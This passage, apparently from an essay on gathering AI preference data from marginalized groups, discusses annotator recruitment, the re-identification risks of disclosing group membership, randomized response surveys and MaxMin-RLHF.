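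Pairing the methods takes time, money and a community willing to work with the developer, and it does not settle who speaks for the group. Sun and colleagues had people with community ties or regional expertise check their reference material, and they recruited one qualified annotator for each of their nine communities. One annotator is better than none but cannot show where a community disagrees. The survey also fails if it cannot reach the people the organisers left out. Even with results from both methods, a developer can still train on the majority's choice.

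### The risk of being counted

Most of these remedies, apart from reweighting on traits that carry no stigma, work better when people say which groups they belong to. A leaked answer could be dangerous for a gay person in a country that punishes homosexuality, or for someone who hides their caste from an employer. Removing names may not be enough to protect them. If a sample of 3,000 has 60 members of a group, and the data also gives five regions, two genders and three age bands, those 60 people are divided among 30 combinations, with an average of two in each. A neighbour who knows that someone took part could work out which record is theirs.

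Conversations reveal even more about participants. Kirk and colleagues replaced names with codes, checked PRISM for personal details and banned users from trying to identify participants, but they acknowledge that privacy risks remain. Following the advice to release every annotator's answers can therefore endanger the people whose answers are hardest to find elsewhere. Developers can reduce the risk by making sensitive questions optional, publishing results only for larger groups, or letting approved researchers analyse the records without downloading them.

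Survey researchers can also use randomized response, which lets them ask about membership in a group without learning who belongs to it. Each participant secretly tosses a coin. On heads they say "yes" whatever the truth, and on tails they answer honestly. If 60 of 3,000 people belong to the group, about 1,530 will say "yes", and only 4% of those will be members. A "yes" therefore reveals very little about anyone, but researchers can still estimate the size of the group. However, they can't tell which preferences come from its members, so they would need a far larger sample to estimate what the group wants.

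MaxMin-RLHF sorts people by their choices rather than their identity, so it avoids the question of whether a sample reaches marginalized groups. This also means nobody can check whether the group it protects is the one that needed protection.

Results for a marginalized group also leave out members who refuse to disclose the trait that defines it. Those who feel safe enough to disclose it may be richer, more urban or more accepted by their families, and they may want different things from a chatbot. Oversampling them would make the estimate more precise but no more accurate for those who stay silent.
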